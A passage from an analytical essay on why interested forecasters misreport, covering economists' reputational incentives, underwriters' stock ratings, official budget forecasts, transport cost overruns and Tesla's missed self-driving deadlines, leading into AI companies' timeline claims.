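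The method rests on strong assumptions. It treats each year's growth as an independent draw, ignores changes in a forecaster's strategy as their reputation develops, and assumes that all forecasters start from the same view of the economy. If they don't, some of the apparent exaggeration is ordinary disagreement. Marinovic and colleagues add that overconfidence would also fit the evidence, since people who overrate their own analysis will give it too much weight even if they aren't trying to win a prize.

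Differences between forecasters give some evidence about their motives. Laster and colleagues sorted forecasters by employer and found that those at banks and industrial companies stayed closest to the consensus, as one would expect if their employers valued accuracy over publicity. In a 1997 version of the paper, they also noted that the consensus beat virtually every forecaster, yet many regularly departed from it by a substantial amount. Mitchell and Pearce studied interest rate and exchange rate forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel, and their results were consistent with independent forecasters making more radical forecasts than those at financial institutions. That difference could still be due to selection, because people with unusual opinions may prefer to work for themselves.

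Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that *Business Week*'s forecasters made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they grew older and more established. Lamont, who had worked for a forecasting firm, told The University of Chicago Magazine that what forecasters "get paid for is their reputation". His finding is consistent with the theory that beginners can't risk a conspicuous mistake, but also with the theory that success makes forecasters overconfident.

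Clustered forecasts are poor evidence of herding, because honest forecasters who know little beyond the public evidence will also cluster, and will miss most booms and recessions. A better test is whether unusually high forecasts tend to turn out too high, which would indicate exaggeration. Marinovic and colleagues describe two studies that found exaggeration in stock analysts' earnings forecasts and another that found signs of herding in analysts' recommendations.

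### Does anonymity remove the motive?

If reputation distorts forecasts, forecasters should be more honest when their names are hidden. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters publishes individual forecasts under code numbers. In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Stark (1997) applied the test from an earlier version of Lamont's paper to this survey and got results that contradicted Lamont's. We would expect this difference if named forecasters were adjusting their forecasts for the sake of their reputations.

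However, Marinovic and colleagues found that the same survey's anonymous forecasts were even more spread out than the named ones in *Business Week*. People in the industry told them that forecasters often seem to send the anonymous survey the numbers they have already prepared for publication. Writing a second, more candid forecast takes effort, and a forecaster may worry that the survey's editor would notice the difference. An anonymous survey may therefore collect the same strategic forecasts that forecasters publish under their own names.

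Exaggeration in an anonymous survey need not be strategic either. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) found that individual professional forecasters typically overreact to their own news while the consensus underreacts, and they attribute this to how people form beliefs. *Forecaster Misbehavior* compares this kind of explanation with the strategic one and finds that forecasters in the Philadelphia survey overreacted to both public and private information. Overconfidence can explain a substantial overreaction to news that every rival has also seen, but a strategic wish to stand out can't easily explain it. The evidence that forecasters exaggerate is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that they do so deliberately.

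### A test with coloured balls

*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment in which 94 participants played a forecasting game. Each ball had a shell and a hidden core, both of which could be blue or orange. In one urn the shell always matched the core, and in the other it revealed nothing about the core. A reporter saw the shell without knowing which urn the ball came from, and reported a forecast of the core's colour. An evaluator saw the report and the core, then estimated the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. The higher this estimate, the more the reporter earned.

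Blue cores were more common, and reporters who saw an orange shell could still report blue. When 6 cores in 10 were blue, an orange shell meant the core was probably orange, so honesty could be an equilibrium. When 8 in 10 were blue, the core was more likely to be blue even if the shell was orange, and the theory predicts everyone will report blue.

Experienced reporters chose the honest strategy 49% of the time in the first case and 37% in the second. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the levels fit the prediction less well. Some people told the truth when it cost them money, as many of Cai and Wang's senders did, and others misreported when honesty would have paid slightly better. When a separate group faced a computer that believed every report, the honest share in the first case was 17 percentage points higher, so reporters seem to misreport partly because they don't expect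 people to trust them.

Evaluators also misjudged reports. When 8 in 10 cores were blue, reporters misreported more often, so a wrong "blue" was weaker evidence about whether the reporter had good information. Yet evaluators punished it more. They put the chance of an informative urn at 30% on average, when reporters' actual behaviour justified 44%. Reporters did not compete with each other in the experiment, so it tests only the reputational theory.

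### Rewards for boldness and rewards for optimism

Neither theory so far makes forecasts too early or too late on average. Marinovic and colleagues add a version in which the market rewards optimism, as it may for a stock analyst whose firm wants business from the companies they cover. If α is the weight on the private signal, the forecast becomes

shift + (1 − α) × consensus + α × private signal.

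The shift is the same for every signal and grows with the reward. Suppose α is 0.5 and a reward for short AI timelines makes forecasts one year earlier. The forecaster whose signal is 4 now says 6 instead of 7, and one whose signal is 16 says 12 instead of 13. Averaging many forecasts offsets bold early dates against bold late ones, but it does not remove the one-year shift they all share.

Pundits are in something close to a contest. Editors reward boldness, as Marcus complained, and someone who was right about AI when nearly everyone else was wrong can benefit from that reputation for years. A listener should therefore move a pundit's unusual date part of the way back towards the consensus. Applying the *Business Week* estimate would halve the distance from the consensus, turning a forecast of 6 years into 8 when the consensus is 10. That estimate is only a rough guide for AGI timelines,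 which have no outcomes yet. The correction also applies to unusually late dates, so a reward for boldness alone gives no reason to think that published timelines are too short.

The long wait for outcomes also changes forecasters' incentives. Marinovic and colleagues point out that if nobody could ever observe the outcome, forecasters who cared only about reputation would repeat the consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe a model by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole in which people who know their own ability exaggerate when evaluators can't see the outcome. AGI forecasters could do both for years, with cautious academics staying near the survey median and confident ones building their reputations on forecasts far from it.

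In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Ottaviani advises firms to trust experts more when what they are forecasting is more uncertain. This advice may not carry over to AI forecasters, even though few subjects are more uncertain than AI. Evaluators in his experiment saw the outcome, the core of a ball, before they judged the reporter, while people who hire or quote AI forecasters usually have to judge them long before the outcome is known. Those people could also ask for forecasts about the next six months, and announce beforehand that they will score them only by distance from the outcome.

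## How biased are interested forecasts in finance and government?

Stock analysts, finance ministries and promoters of new railways forecast results that are known within a few years, so researchers have been able to check thousands of their forecasts. These forecasters often gain if their audience believes good news, and on average they have been too optimistic. Official growth forecasts for the year ahead were a fraction of a percentage point too high, while rail promoters forecast about twice as many passengers as turned up. Several of the exceptions are pessimistic forecasts by people who had a reason to forecast low and then beat the forecast.

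### Analysts whose employers sold the shares

When a company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO), it pays an investment bank, the underwriter, to price and sell them. The same bank employs analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. If an analyst criticises a client, the bank may lose that client's next share sale. A Morgan Stanley memo from the early 1990s gave the firm's policy as "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

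*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) covers 391 American IPOs from 1990 and 1991. Within a year of the IPO, analysts issued 214 new "buy" recommendations on these shares, 112 from the lead underwriter's analysts and 102 from analysts at other firms. Michaely and Womack compared each recommended share's return over the following year with the returns of companies of similar size. The shares recommended by underwriters' analysts did 5.3% worse than this benchmark and those recommended by other analysts did 13.1% better, a gap of 18.4 percentage points. Controlling for company size, industry and timing reduced the gap to 15.5 points.

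Underwriters' recommendations did not earn better returns than other analysts' recommendations, even though underwriters study a company closely before selling its shares. Poor judgment alone doesn't seem to explain this, because 12 of the 14 largest underwriters did better with companies they recommended but had not brought to market. Underwriters' analysts tended to recommend a client after its share price had fallen, when it most needed help, whereas other analysts tended to recommend shares that had been rising.

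This evidence does not show that the analysts disbelieved their own recommendations. Michaely and Womack point out that a company may choose the bank that thinks most highly of it, and that analysts who helped to sell a company may become attached to their first opinion. The roughly 30 investment professionals they surveyed thought conflict of interest was a more likely explanation, but the survey was small and measured only opinion.

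Investors seem to have discounted the underwriters' advice, but not nearly enough. Share prices rose by 2.7% around a recommendation from an underwriter and by 4.4% around one from anyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap over the following year was about ten times as large. The receivers in Cai and Wang's laboratory experiment also corrected too little. Analysts at the banks that sell Anthropic's shares will have a similar conflict of interest, although regulators have since tightened the rules on analysts' pay.

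### What optimism earns an analyst

Optimism can help analysts even when their bank has no shares to sell. They learn a lot from a company's managers, who prefer to talk to analysts who write favourably about the company. Lim (2001), in *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias*, models an analyst who accepts some bias in exchange for better access to managers.

Suppose an analyst without access to a company's managers typically misses its earnings by 3 cents a share. Adding 1 cent to the forecast keeps the managers willing to share information, which cuts the random part of the error to 2 cents. The average squared error falls from 9 to 1 + 4 = 5, so the biased forecast is more accurate. Lim found that individual analysts' forecasts varied with the characteristics of analysts and companies as the model predicts. An analyst who cares only about accuracy might therefore misreport, and clients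 who knew the size of the bias could subtract it and be better informed than if the analyst had been candid.

Employers reward optimism too. In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), Hong and Kubik followed roughly 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000. They couldn't see salaries, so they tracked analysts' moves between the ten or so most prestigious firms and the rest. They scored analysts on accuracy and on how often their earnings forecasts were above the average forecast of other analysts covering the same company.

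Both accuracy and optimism helped analysts' careers. The least accurate analysts were about 62% more likely than others to move down to a less prestigious firm, and the most accurate were about 52% more likely to move up. Among equally accurate analysts, the most optimistic tenth were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. The 90% increase was from a low base. Fewer than 3% of experienced analysts at less prestigious firms moved up in a typical year, and great optimism added about 2.5 percentage points to that chance.

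Inaccuracy harmed analysts' careers less when they covered companies their own firm had underwritten, and optimism protected them more against moving to a less prestigious firm. Accuracy also mattered less during the stock market boom of 1996 to 2000 than it had before. Hong and Kubik mention that Merrill Lynch replaced Jonathan Cohen, who relied on valuation models, with Henry Blodget, who was happy to follow managers' projections. Blodget may have believed those projections, in which case the firm got optimistic forecasts by selecting an optimist, as O hEigeartaigh suspects AI companies do.

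### The falling path of earnings forecasts

Analysts revise their forecasts of a company's earnings many times before the company announces them. *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) tracked these revisions from 1984 to 2001. In every period examined, the median forecast was too high almost a year before the announcement and came down steadily as the date approached. In the 1980s it was still slightly too high at the end, but from about 1992 it finished slightly too low, typically by only a cent a share.

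Beating the latest forecast by even a cent matters because investors tend to reward a company for it, even if analysts expected far more a year earlier. During the 1990s, managers had more reason to want investors to react well to earnings announcements. Share options had grown to almost half of chief executives' pay by 1994, and after a 1988 law on insider trading, companies increasingly restricted managers' share sales to the weeks after an announcement.

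Richardson and colleagues checked whether the pattern was stronger when managers were about to sell shares. In a sample of 53,653 company-quarters, companies met or beat the final forecast 66% of the time when insiders went on to sell more shares than they bought, and 54% of the time when they didn't. Where the first forecast of the quarter had been too high, forecasts fell to a level the company could meet 27% of the time when insiders went on to be net sellers, and 21% of the time when they didn't.

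The evidence for a link with insider selling is weaker than the evidence that forecasts fall over time. The companies whose managers sold were larger and more profitable, a difference the researchers tried to control for. Causation could also run the other way, because when a company beats its forecast for ordinary reasons, its share price rises, and a high price tempts managers to sell.

An analyst may gain from forecasting high in January and low in December for the same company and year, so averaging the errors over the year could make the forecasts look nearly unbiased. Feng and McVay (2010) found that analysts who wanted to please managers put too much weight on the managers' guidance when revising short-term forecasts. This made the forecasts less accurate, but the analysts' banks tended to win the company's underwriting business afterwards.

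Low forecasts don't necessarily mislead an analyst's own clients. According to a news item from Washington University in St. Louis, researchers there found that analysts leave good news out of their earnings forecasts but convey it through the text of their reports and their share price targets. People who see only the published forecast get the distorted version, like the credulous listeners in Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani's model.

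### Budget offices

A government that forecasts fast growth can plan to spend more without announcing a larger deficit. In 2001 the White House predicted budget surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which helped persuade Congress to cut taxes. The ten-year outlook soon changed to a deficit of about the same size.

*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) covers official forecasts from 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average, governments overstated their budget balance by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. They overstated economic growth by 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points at the same horizons. When growth fell one percentage point short of forecast, the budget balance usually fell short by about half a percent of GDP, so over-optimism about growth can explain roughly 0.9 points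 of the 1.5-point overstatement three years ahead.

The forecasts were worse in booms. For each percentage point by which output exceeded its long-run trend, growth forecasts for three years ahead were too high by another 0.67 points. Officials expected booms to continue but thought slumps would end, so their forecasts were also poor in slumps.

Some of this is bad luck, because many of the European series ran only from 2001 to 2009 and so include forecasts for the financial crisis, which few people with no stake in the matter predicted either. Frankel acknowledges that an official forecast may also be a target that ministers sincerely mean to hit before spending slips. Comparing governments with outside forecasters of the same economy deals with the first problem. Masahiro Ashiya made one such comparison and found that the Japanese government's growth forecasts were 0.7 percentage points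 too high 16 months ahead and significantly less accurate than private ones.

Jonung and Larch (2004), in *Improving Fiscal Policy in the EU*, compared official forecasts in Europe with those of the European Commission. Italy overstated its growth by around 0.6 points a year and Germany also had a strong bias, while Britain was an exception. Martin (2013), in discussion slides also titled *Improving fiscal policy in the EU*, accepts that the official forecasts were too optimistic but asks why the study covered only four countries. Germany's own forecasts were 0.95 points too high on average, while the Commission's forecasts for Germany were 0.24 points too high. Martin thinks the Commission's advantage elsewhere was overstated. If so, much of the optimism in the other countries was an error that the Commission shared, which makes it weak evidence of a political motive.

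Better evidence of a motive comes from the euro area's rule that a government's deficit should not exceed 3% of GDP. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, every year until the crisis of 2010, most euro countries with deficits above the limit forecast that their future deficits would be below it. General optimism would not explain why the forecasts were so consistently below that particular limit. Frankel also found that in the five years before countries joined the euro, when admission depended on their actual deficits, their growth forecasts were too optimistic but their budget forecasts were not.

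Some governments' forecasts are too pessimistic. Canada underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s, then overestimated them for a decade after 1994, perhaps to avoid missing its new target of a balanced budget. The European Union reformed its rules in the early 2010s, partly to improve official forecasts, and *Are official forecasts of output growth in the EU still biased?* (2020) finds that growth forecasts under the new rules were too pessimistic. Chile, which kept politicians away from its forecasts, underestimated its growth a year ahead by 0.8 percentage points.

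The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts the economies of countries that owe it money. Axel Dreher, Silvia Marchesi and James Vreeland examined its forecasts for 157 countries between 1999 and 2005 and found that it predicted lower inflation for countries with large IMF loans. The IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* of October 2024 reported that public debt had turned out, on average, about 10% of GDP higher than projected five years earlier. That error is large, but it includes the pandemic, and the IMF published it to warn governments against trusting such projections.

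### Railways, bridges and roads

Promoters of a public project are more likely to get approval if they forecast a low cost and heavy use. Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl (2002) compared the actual costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries with the estimates in force when authorities decided to build, adjusting for inflation. Almost nine in ten projects cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Estimates had not improved over the 70 years the data covered.

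A companion study of 210 projects, published in 2005 by the same researchers, examined demand forecasts. Rail projects attracted about 51% fewer passengers than forecast, so the average forecast was roughly double the actual ridership. Half of the road forecasts missed by more than 20%, but traffic was on average slightly heavier than predicted, so road forecasts evidently lacked the upward bias of rail forecasts. Rail promoters may have had more to gain from high numbers, although it is also harder to predict how many drivers will switch to a train than how many will use a wider road.

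### "Error or lie?"

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues subtitled their 2002 paper "Error or Lie?" and concluded that the answer was mostly lying. They reasoned that honest forecasts should miss in both directions and become more accurate as forecasters gain experience, but these forecasts did neither. They also relied on interviews by Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, in which planners, engineers and economists said they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors and get projects started.

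Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau (2013) showed that cost overruns can arise without dishonesty. Suppose 20 possible railways would each cost £100 million. Honest but imprecise engineers estimate ten at £80 million and ten at £120 million, so their estimates are right on average. The government builds only the ten estimated at less than £100 million, and all of them overrun by 25%. The other ten would have come in under budget, but nobody finds out because they are never built.

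Selection of this kind would also persist for 70 years if nobody corrected for it, so we can't tell lying from selection by the one-sidedness of the errors or the lack of improvement. It is harder to believe that selection explains the whole 45% for railways. That would require honest estimates to be very imprecise and governments to choose projects largely on the basis of those estimates, but politicians often want a particular line for other reasons.

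Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) made two further objections. First, the project built often differs from the one costed, because a line gains stations or a road gains a tunnel after approval. Second, the size of an overrun depends on the starting date. If a railway's estimate is £100 million at the decision to build and £125 million when the contractor signs, and it finally costs £130 million, the overrun is 30% from the first date and 4% from the second. Measuring from the contract date shows how well the contractor controlled costs. Flyvbjerg measured from the earlier date, which seems right for judging the estimates authorities were given before they committed themselves, and promoters who know that projects usually grow could allow for this in their estimates.

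Wachs's interviews are the only evidence here about what forecasters believed, and they cover a limited number of American cases. They justify the word "lie" for those cases but not for 258 projects in 20 countries. Flyvbjerg later gave more weight to sincere optimism and suggested that deliberate misrepresentation matters most where political pressure is strong.

### Where the bias was largest

The table compares the main results. The units differ, so a bigger number in one row does not necessarily mean a worse bias.

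| Forecast | Sample | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters' "buy" ratings (Michaely and Womack) | 214 ratings after US IPOs, 1990–91 | Ratings by other firms | One-year return 18.4 points lower |
| Final quarterly earnings forecast (Richardson and colleagues) | 53,653 company-quarters, 1984–2001 | Quarters without net insider selling | Company met or beat it 66% of the time, against 54% |
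| Official budget balance (Frankel) | 33 countries | Outcome | Too high by 0.2%, 0.8% and 1.5% of GDP at one, two and three years |
| Official growth (Frankel) | 33 countries | Outcome | Too high by 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 points at one, two and three years |
| German official growth (Martin) | Germany | European Commission | Too high by 0.95 points, against 0.24 |
| Construction cost (Flyvbjerg and colleagues) | 258 transport projects | Outcome | Cost 28% above estimate; railways 45% |
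| Rail passengers (Flyvbjerg and colleagues) | Rail projects among 210 transport projects | Outcome | Use 51% below forecast |

Forecasts made further ahead of the outcome were more optimistic, both among official forecasts and among earnings forecasts made in the year before the announcement. Frankel thinks greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. The increase in his data may be partly due to a change of sample, since fewer than 30 countries, nearly all of them European, published three-year forecasts. Forecasts that put AGI five or ten years away have longer horizons than most of the forecasts in the table.

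Weak checking also seems to increase bias. Budget forecasts were unbiased while countries were waiting for admission to the euro, when other governments would examine the actual deficit. After admission, the penalty was a fine that few expected anyone to impose, and over-optimism increased in booms. The evidence that larger stakes increase bias is weaker, because researchers can't assign stakes at random. The best evidence is that brokerage firms cared less about accuracy when they had underwritten the shares.

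The direction of the bias depends on what the forecaster will be held accountable for. Canadian officials who had to meet a budget target and companies about to announce earnings had reason to prefer forecasts they could beat. By the same logic, a publicly traded AI company would want cautious forecasts of next quarter's revenue, even while its executives made bold forecasts about AGI.

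## How did the promises of self-driving cars turn out?

Companies that develop self-driving cars have been making forecasts about AI with specific dates for more than a decade, and most of those dates have passed. Elon Musk, who runs the electric car maker Tesla, has made more of these forecasts than anyone else. Tesla had a stake in them because from 2016 it sold a software package called *Full Self-Driving* (FSD), and buyers were paying partly for what Tesla said the package would become. FSD steers, brakes and navigates, but the driver still has to watch the road.

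### Tesla's promises

The table lists 18 of the main promises by Musk and his colleagues. A *robotaxi* is a taxi with no human driver, and a *safety monitor* is an employee who rides in the car and can stop it. The lead time runs from the month of the promise to the latest month that would meet it, so a promise for "this year" has a December deadline.

| Said | Promise | Due | Lead (months) | Outcome |
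|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2015 | Full autonomy in about three years | Oct 2018 | 36 | Not met |
| Jun 2016 | Complete autonomy in under two years | Jun 2018 | 24 | Not met |
| Oct 2016 | Los Angeles to New York without a touch | Dec 2017 | 14 | Not met |
| May 2017 | Drivers can sleep at the wheel | May 2019 | 24 | Not met |
| Nov 2018 | Full self-driving "next year" | Dec 2019 | 13 | Not met |
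| Apr 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | Dec 2020 | 20 | None in 2020 |
| Jul 2020 | Basic functions for driving anywhere unaided | Dec 2020 | 5 | Not met |
| Jan 2021 | Car drives itself more reliably than a person | Dec 2021 | 11 | Not met |
| Apr 2022 | Software matches human drivers | Dec 2022 | 8 | Not met |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy | Dec 2023 | 7 | Not met |
| Oct 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | Dec 2025 | 14 | Not met |
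| Jan 2025 | Paid rides in Austin with nobody at the wheel or supervising | Jun 2025 | 5 | Began on time, but with monitors |
| Jan 2025 | Owners can add their cars to the robotaxi fleet | Dec 2026 | 23 | Now expected in spring 2027 |
| Jul 2025 | Autonomous rides for half the US population | Dec 2025 | 5 | Not met |
| Oct 2025 | Robotaxis in 8–10 metropolitan areas | Dec 2025 | 2 | Two areas, with staff in the cars |
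| Jan 2026 | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the US | Dec 2026 | 11 | Eight areas in two states by November |
| Oct 2026 | First owners' cars join the fleet | Jun 2027 | 8 | Not yet due |
| Dec 2026 | Teslas can drive themselves worldwide | Dec 2027 | 12 | Not yet due |

Fourteen of these promises have fallen due, and Tesla kept none of them in full. The median time between a promise and its deadline was 24 months for the four promises made from 2015 to 2017, and 9.5 months for both the six made from 2018 to 2023 and the eight made since then. In November 2018, Musk expected full self-driving by the end of 2019. In December 2026, according to the dpa-AFX report *Musk* (2026), he expected it worldwide by the end of 2027. The expected date moved 96 months later in the 97 months between those two statements.

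Some of the lead times are short only because the promise was for "this year" and was made in July. The later promises are also often narrower, and Tesla came closer to keeping those. In January 2025, Musk promised paid rides that June in cars with no human driver, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says Tesla will launch a robotaxi service in Austin*. Rides began in June with a monitor in every car, and the first without one followed in January 2026, seven months late. Musk also met some very specific targets, such as having a Tesla drive itself from the factory to a customer's home in June 2025.

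Recent promises are more hedged, which makes them harder to score. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab gets a for sale date at last* (2026) quotes Tesla's head of engineering as "trying to" deliver the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, to customers by the end of 2026. In November, Musk wrote that trials of owners' cars "may" start the next month, according to IBTimes UK's *'Coming Soon'* (2026). A month earlier, Tesla had told investors to expect the first owners' cars around the second quarter of 2027. Lambert's *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (2026) notes that these cars would drive unsupervised only where Tesla's robotaxis already operate.

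### What other companies promised

| Company | Said | Promise | What it delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (its project became Waymo) | Sep 2012 | Ordinary people using self-driving cars within five years | Driverless rides for the public near Phoenix from October 2020 |
| Nissan | Aug 2013 | Self-driving cars on sale by 2020 | Hands-off motorway driving in 2019, with the driver watching |
| Ford | Aug 2016 | Taxis without steering wheels, in volume, in 2021 | None; the venture it backed, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
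| Lyft | Sep 2016 | Most rides in self-driving cars within five years | Sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| Uber | 2016, in internal plans | 75,000 self-driving cars in 2019 | Sold its self-driving unit after a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| GM's Cruise | Nov 2017 | Robotaxis in big cities in 2019 | Paid driverless rides in San Francisco from 2022; GM stopped funding them in December 2024 |
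| Waymo | Mar 2018 | Up to 20,000 more cars in two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | About 70,000 trips a day in 2026 |

These companies' forecasts were all too early as well, although most gave themselves about five years or more, while Tesla gave itself two in the same period. They also reacted differently from Tesla when they fell behind. In April 2019, the month Musk promised a million robotaxis, Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, said the company had overestimated how soon autonomous vehicles would arrive.

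### Where driverless service stands in late 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, is well ahead. Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Scales Toward 1 Million Weekly Rides After California Approval For Expansion* (2026) reports that it was providing 500,000 paid rides a week in August, with no driver or monitor in the car. By late October it operated in 15 American cities, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026), up from six metropolitan areas in February. Waymo had planned to add more than 20 cities in 2026, so it may miss a target too. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion between July and September on revenue of $372 million.

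Tesla runs taxis without a safety monitor in eight metropolitan areas, five in Texas and three in Florida. These rides began in Dallas and Houston in April, according to Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026). They began in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, according to The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* (2026), a Reuters report. Tesla's taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area still have a safety driver.

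By October, Texas had authorised 362 ordinary Teslas and 449 Cybercabs to run driverless, according to MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026). That is about one car for every 1,200 that Musk promised for 2020. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, told investors that month that he saw a clear path to millions of vehicles "in the coming months", but gave no timetable. American rules also generally require a brake pedal, which the Cybercab lacks. Manufacturers can get an exemption for at most 2,500 cars a year, and Tesla has not requested one, according to cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern*.

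Tesla's progress has been hard to follow partly because the company and its followers use "robotaxi" and "unsupervised" loosely. In October 2025 Tesla (2025) told shareholders that it had launched a Bay Area service "using Robotaxi technology". Electrek's *Tesla is trying to deceive investors* objected that Tesla had no licence to run autonomous taxis in California. The summary in Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) counted a quarter of a million "unsupervised" miles in Austin, where every car then carried a safety monitor. In January 2026 Musk announced rides with "no safety monitor in the car", but other cars were following the robotaxis, and SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised* suspected that the monitors had moved into the following cars. By August there was better evidence of unsupervised rides. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi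 fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported that none of 170 tracked rides in the city had a monitor.

### What the promises earned and what they cost

Tesla charged up to $15,000 for Full Self-Driving in 2022. It has since ended one-time purchases in most markets and charges American subscribers $99 a month, according to Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (2026). Hargreaves Lansdown's *Tesla (Q3 Results)* gives 1.74 million subscriptions, including outright purchases. More than half of these customers now pay monthly, and at the American price their payments would bring in over $1 billion a year.

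We can't credit all of this to the promises, because the software has improved and many people may want it as it is. More than 75% of new Teslas in North America now come with FSD, but Tesla has withdrawn Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system, so buyers who want the car to steer itself within a lane have to subscribe to FSD.

The effect on Tesla's share price is potentially much larger. Reuters attributes the company's value of about $1.4 trillion partly to hopes for self-driving software and robotaxis, and Marcus attributes a share price of nearly 400 times earnings to Musk's mastery of hype. The shares rose by more than 4% after the January announcement. They fell after the October call at which Elluswamy spoke of millions of vehicles, although Tesla also reported a sharp fall in profit that day. Musk's pay depends on Tesla's market value and on operating targets, including a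 million robotaxis.

Promises can also attract engineers. Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers* reports that, alongside the January news, Musk invited people to join Tesla if they wanted to solve "real-world AI", which he said would probably lead to AGI. Nobody seems to have measured how many joined because of the invitation.

Early customers bore much of the cost. From October 2016 Tesla said that every new car had the hardware it needed for full self-driving, but in January 2025 Musk admitted that many older cars would need a new computer. Shareholders voted a question about these upgrades into the top five for the October 2026 earnings call. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla didn't answer it. Investors could discount Musk's dates, but these buyers had already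 paid, so they resemble the credulous listeners in Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani's model.

### The regulator and the courts

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 the DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state, but the DMV first gave the company time to correct its marketing. Tesla stopped using the name Autopilot in California, and in February 2026 the DMV announced it would not suspend the licences. Tesla has sued to overturn the finding.

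In the main consumer case, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled in August 2025 that Californian buyers of FSD could sue Tesla as a class over its claim that their cars had all the necessary hardware. The ruling did not decide whether Tesla had deceived them. In a separate case that month, a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, and the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

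Investors have had less success. They sued in February 2023, alleging that Musk had misled them about when Tesla's cars would drive themselves. A judge dismissed the suit in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that Musk's statements were "puffery", or vague corporate optimism, but let the investors try again. Other shareholders filed a new suit in Texas in August 2025 over claims about the robotaxi service. So far, Tesla has lost over its descriptions of what its cars could already do, not over the dates it missed.

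### Hard problem, planning fallacy or strategic promise?

Many experts with little to gain were less wrong about self-driving than the companies, which suggests that the difficulty was at least partly foreseeable. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2014 on a poll of about 500 specialists at a symposium on automated vehicles, in which more than half said they would not trust a fully robotic car to take their children to school before 2030. Some of them worked in the industry, so they are an imperfect control group, but the poll avoids picking out only the sceptics who turned out to be right. Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, wrote in 2016 that cars able to drive everywhere would not arrive until about 2075.

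Outsiders could also be too pessimistic. In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo has arguably offered one in San Francisco since 2024.

Unexpected difficulty also can't explain why Tesla's lead times stayed so short. In July 2021 Musk wrote that he "didn't expect it to be so hard". He should then have moved the date well into the future, but his promises in 2022 and 2023 were each for the end of that year. Regulators can't explain most of the delay either. ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Elluswamy still considered the main obstacles technological.

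The *planning fallacy* is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. This fits the early forecasts well. Uber's forecast of 75,000 cars appeared in internal plans that became public only through a lawsuit, so it was probably not meant to impress outsiders. GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, which suggests that its managers believed much of what they said. But we would expect outsiders to forecast more accurately than insiders under either the planning fallacy or strategic promising, so we can't use the expert forecasts to determine which one explains the insiders' errors.

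Tesla's statements to different audiences are more informative. In March 2021 its director of Autopilot software told the California DMV that Musk's public timeline did not match "engineering reality", according to the agency's memo of the meeting. The memo also records that Musk was extrapolating from rates of improvement, so he may have been sincerely optimistic. In a 2016 promotional video, Tesla claimed that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, but Elluswamy later testified that the car had followed a route mapped in advance and that drivers had intervened during test runs. This is good evidence that Tesla misrepresented what its cars could do at the time, though it doesn't establish whether Musk believed his timelines.

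A wrong forecast is least likely to be an honest mistake when it covers only a few weeks, because a company knows a lot about its near future. Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reports that Tesla, then operating robotaxis in two metropolitan areas, expected to operate them in 8 to 10 by the end of the year, ten weeks later. Musk might have believed this, but Tesla's managers must have known how many permits, cars and trained staff they had in each city, and an investor could have asked for those numbers.

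## Do AI companies' timeline claims follow their commercial interests?

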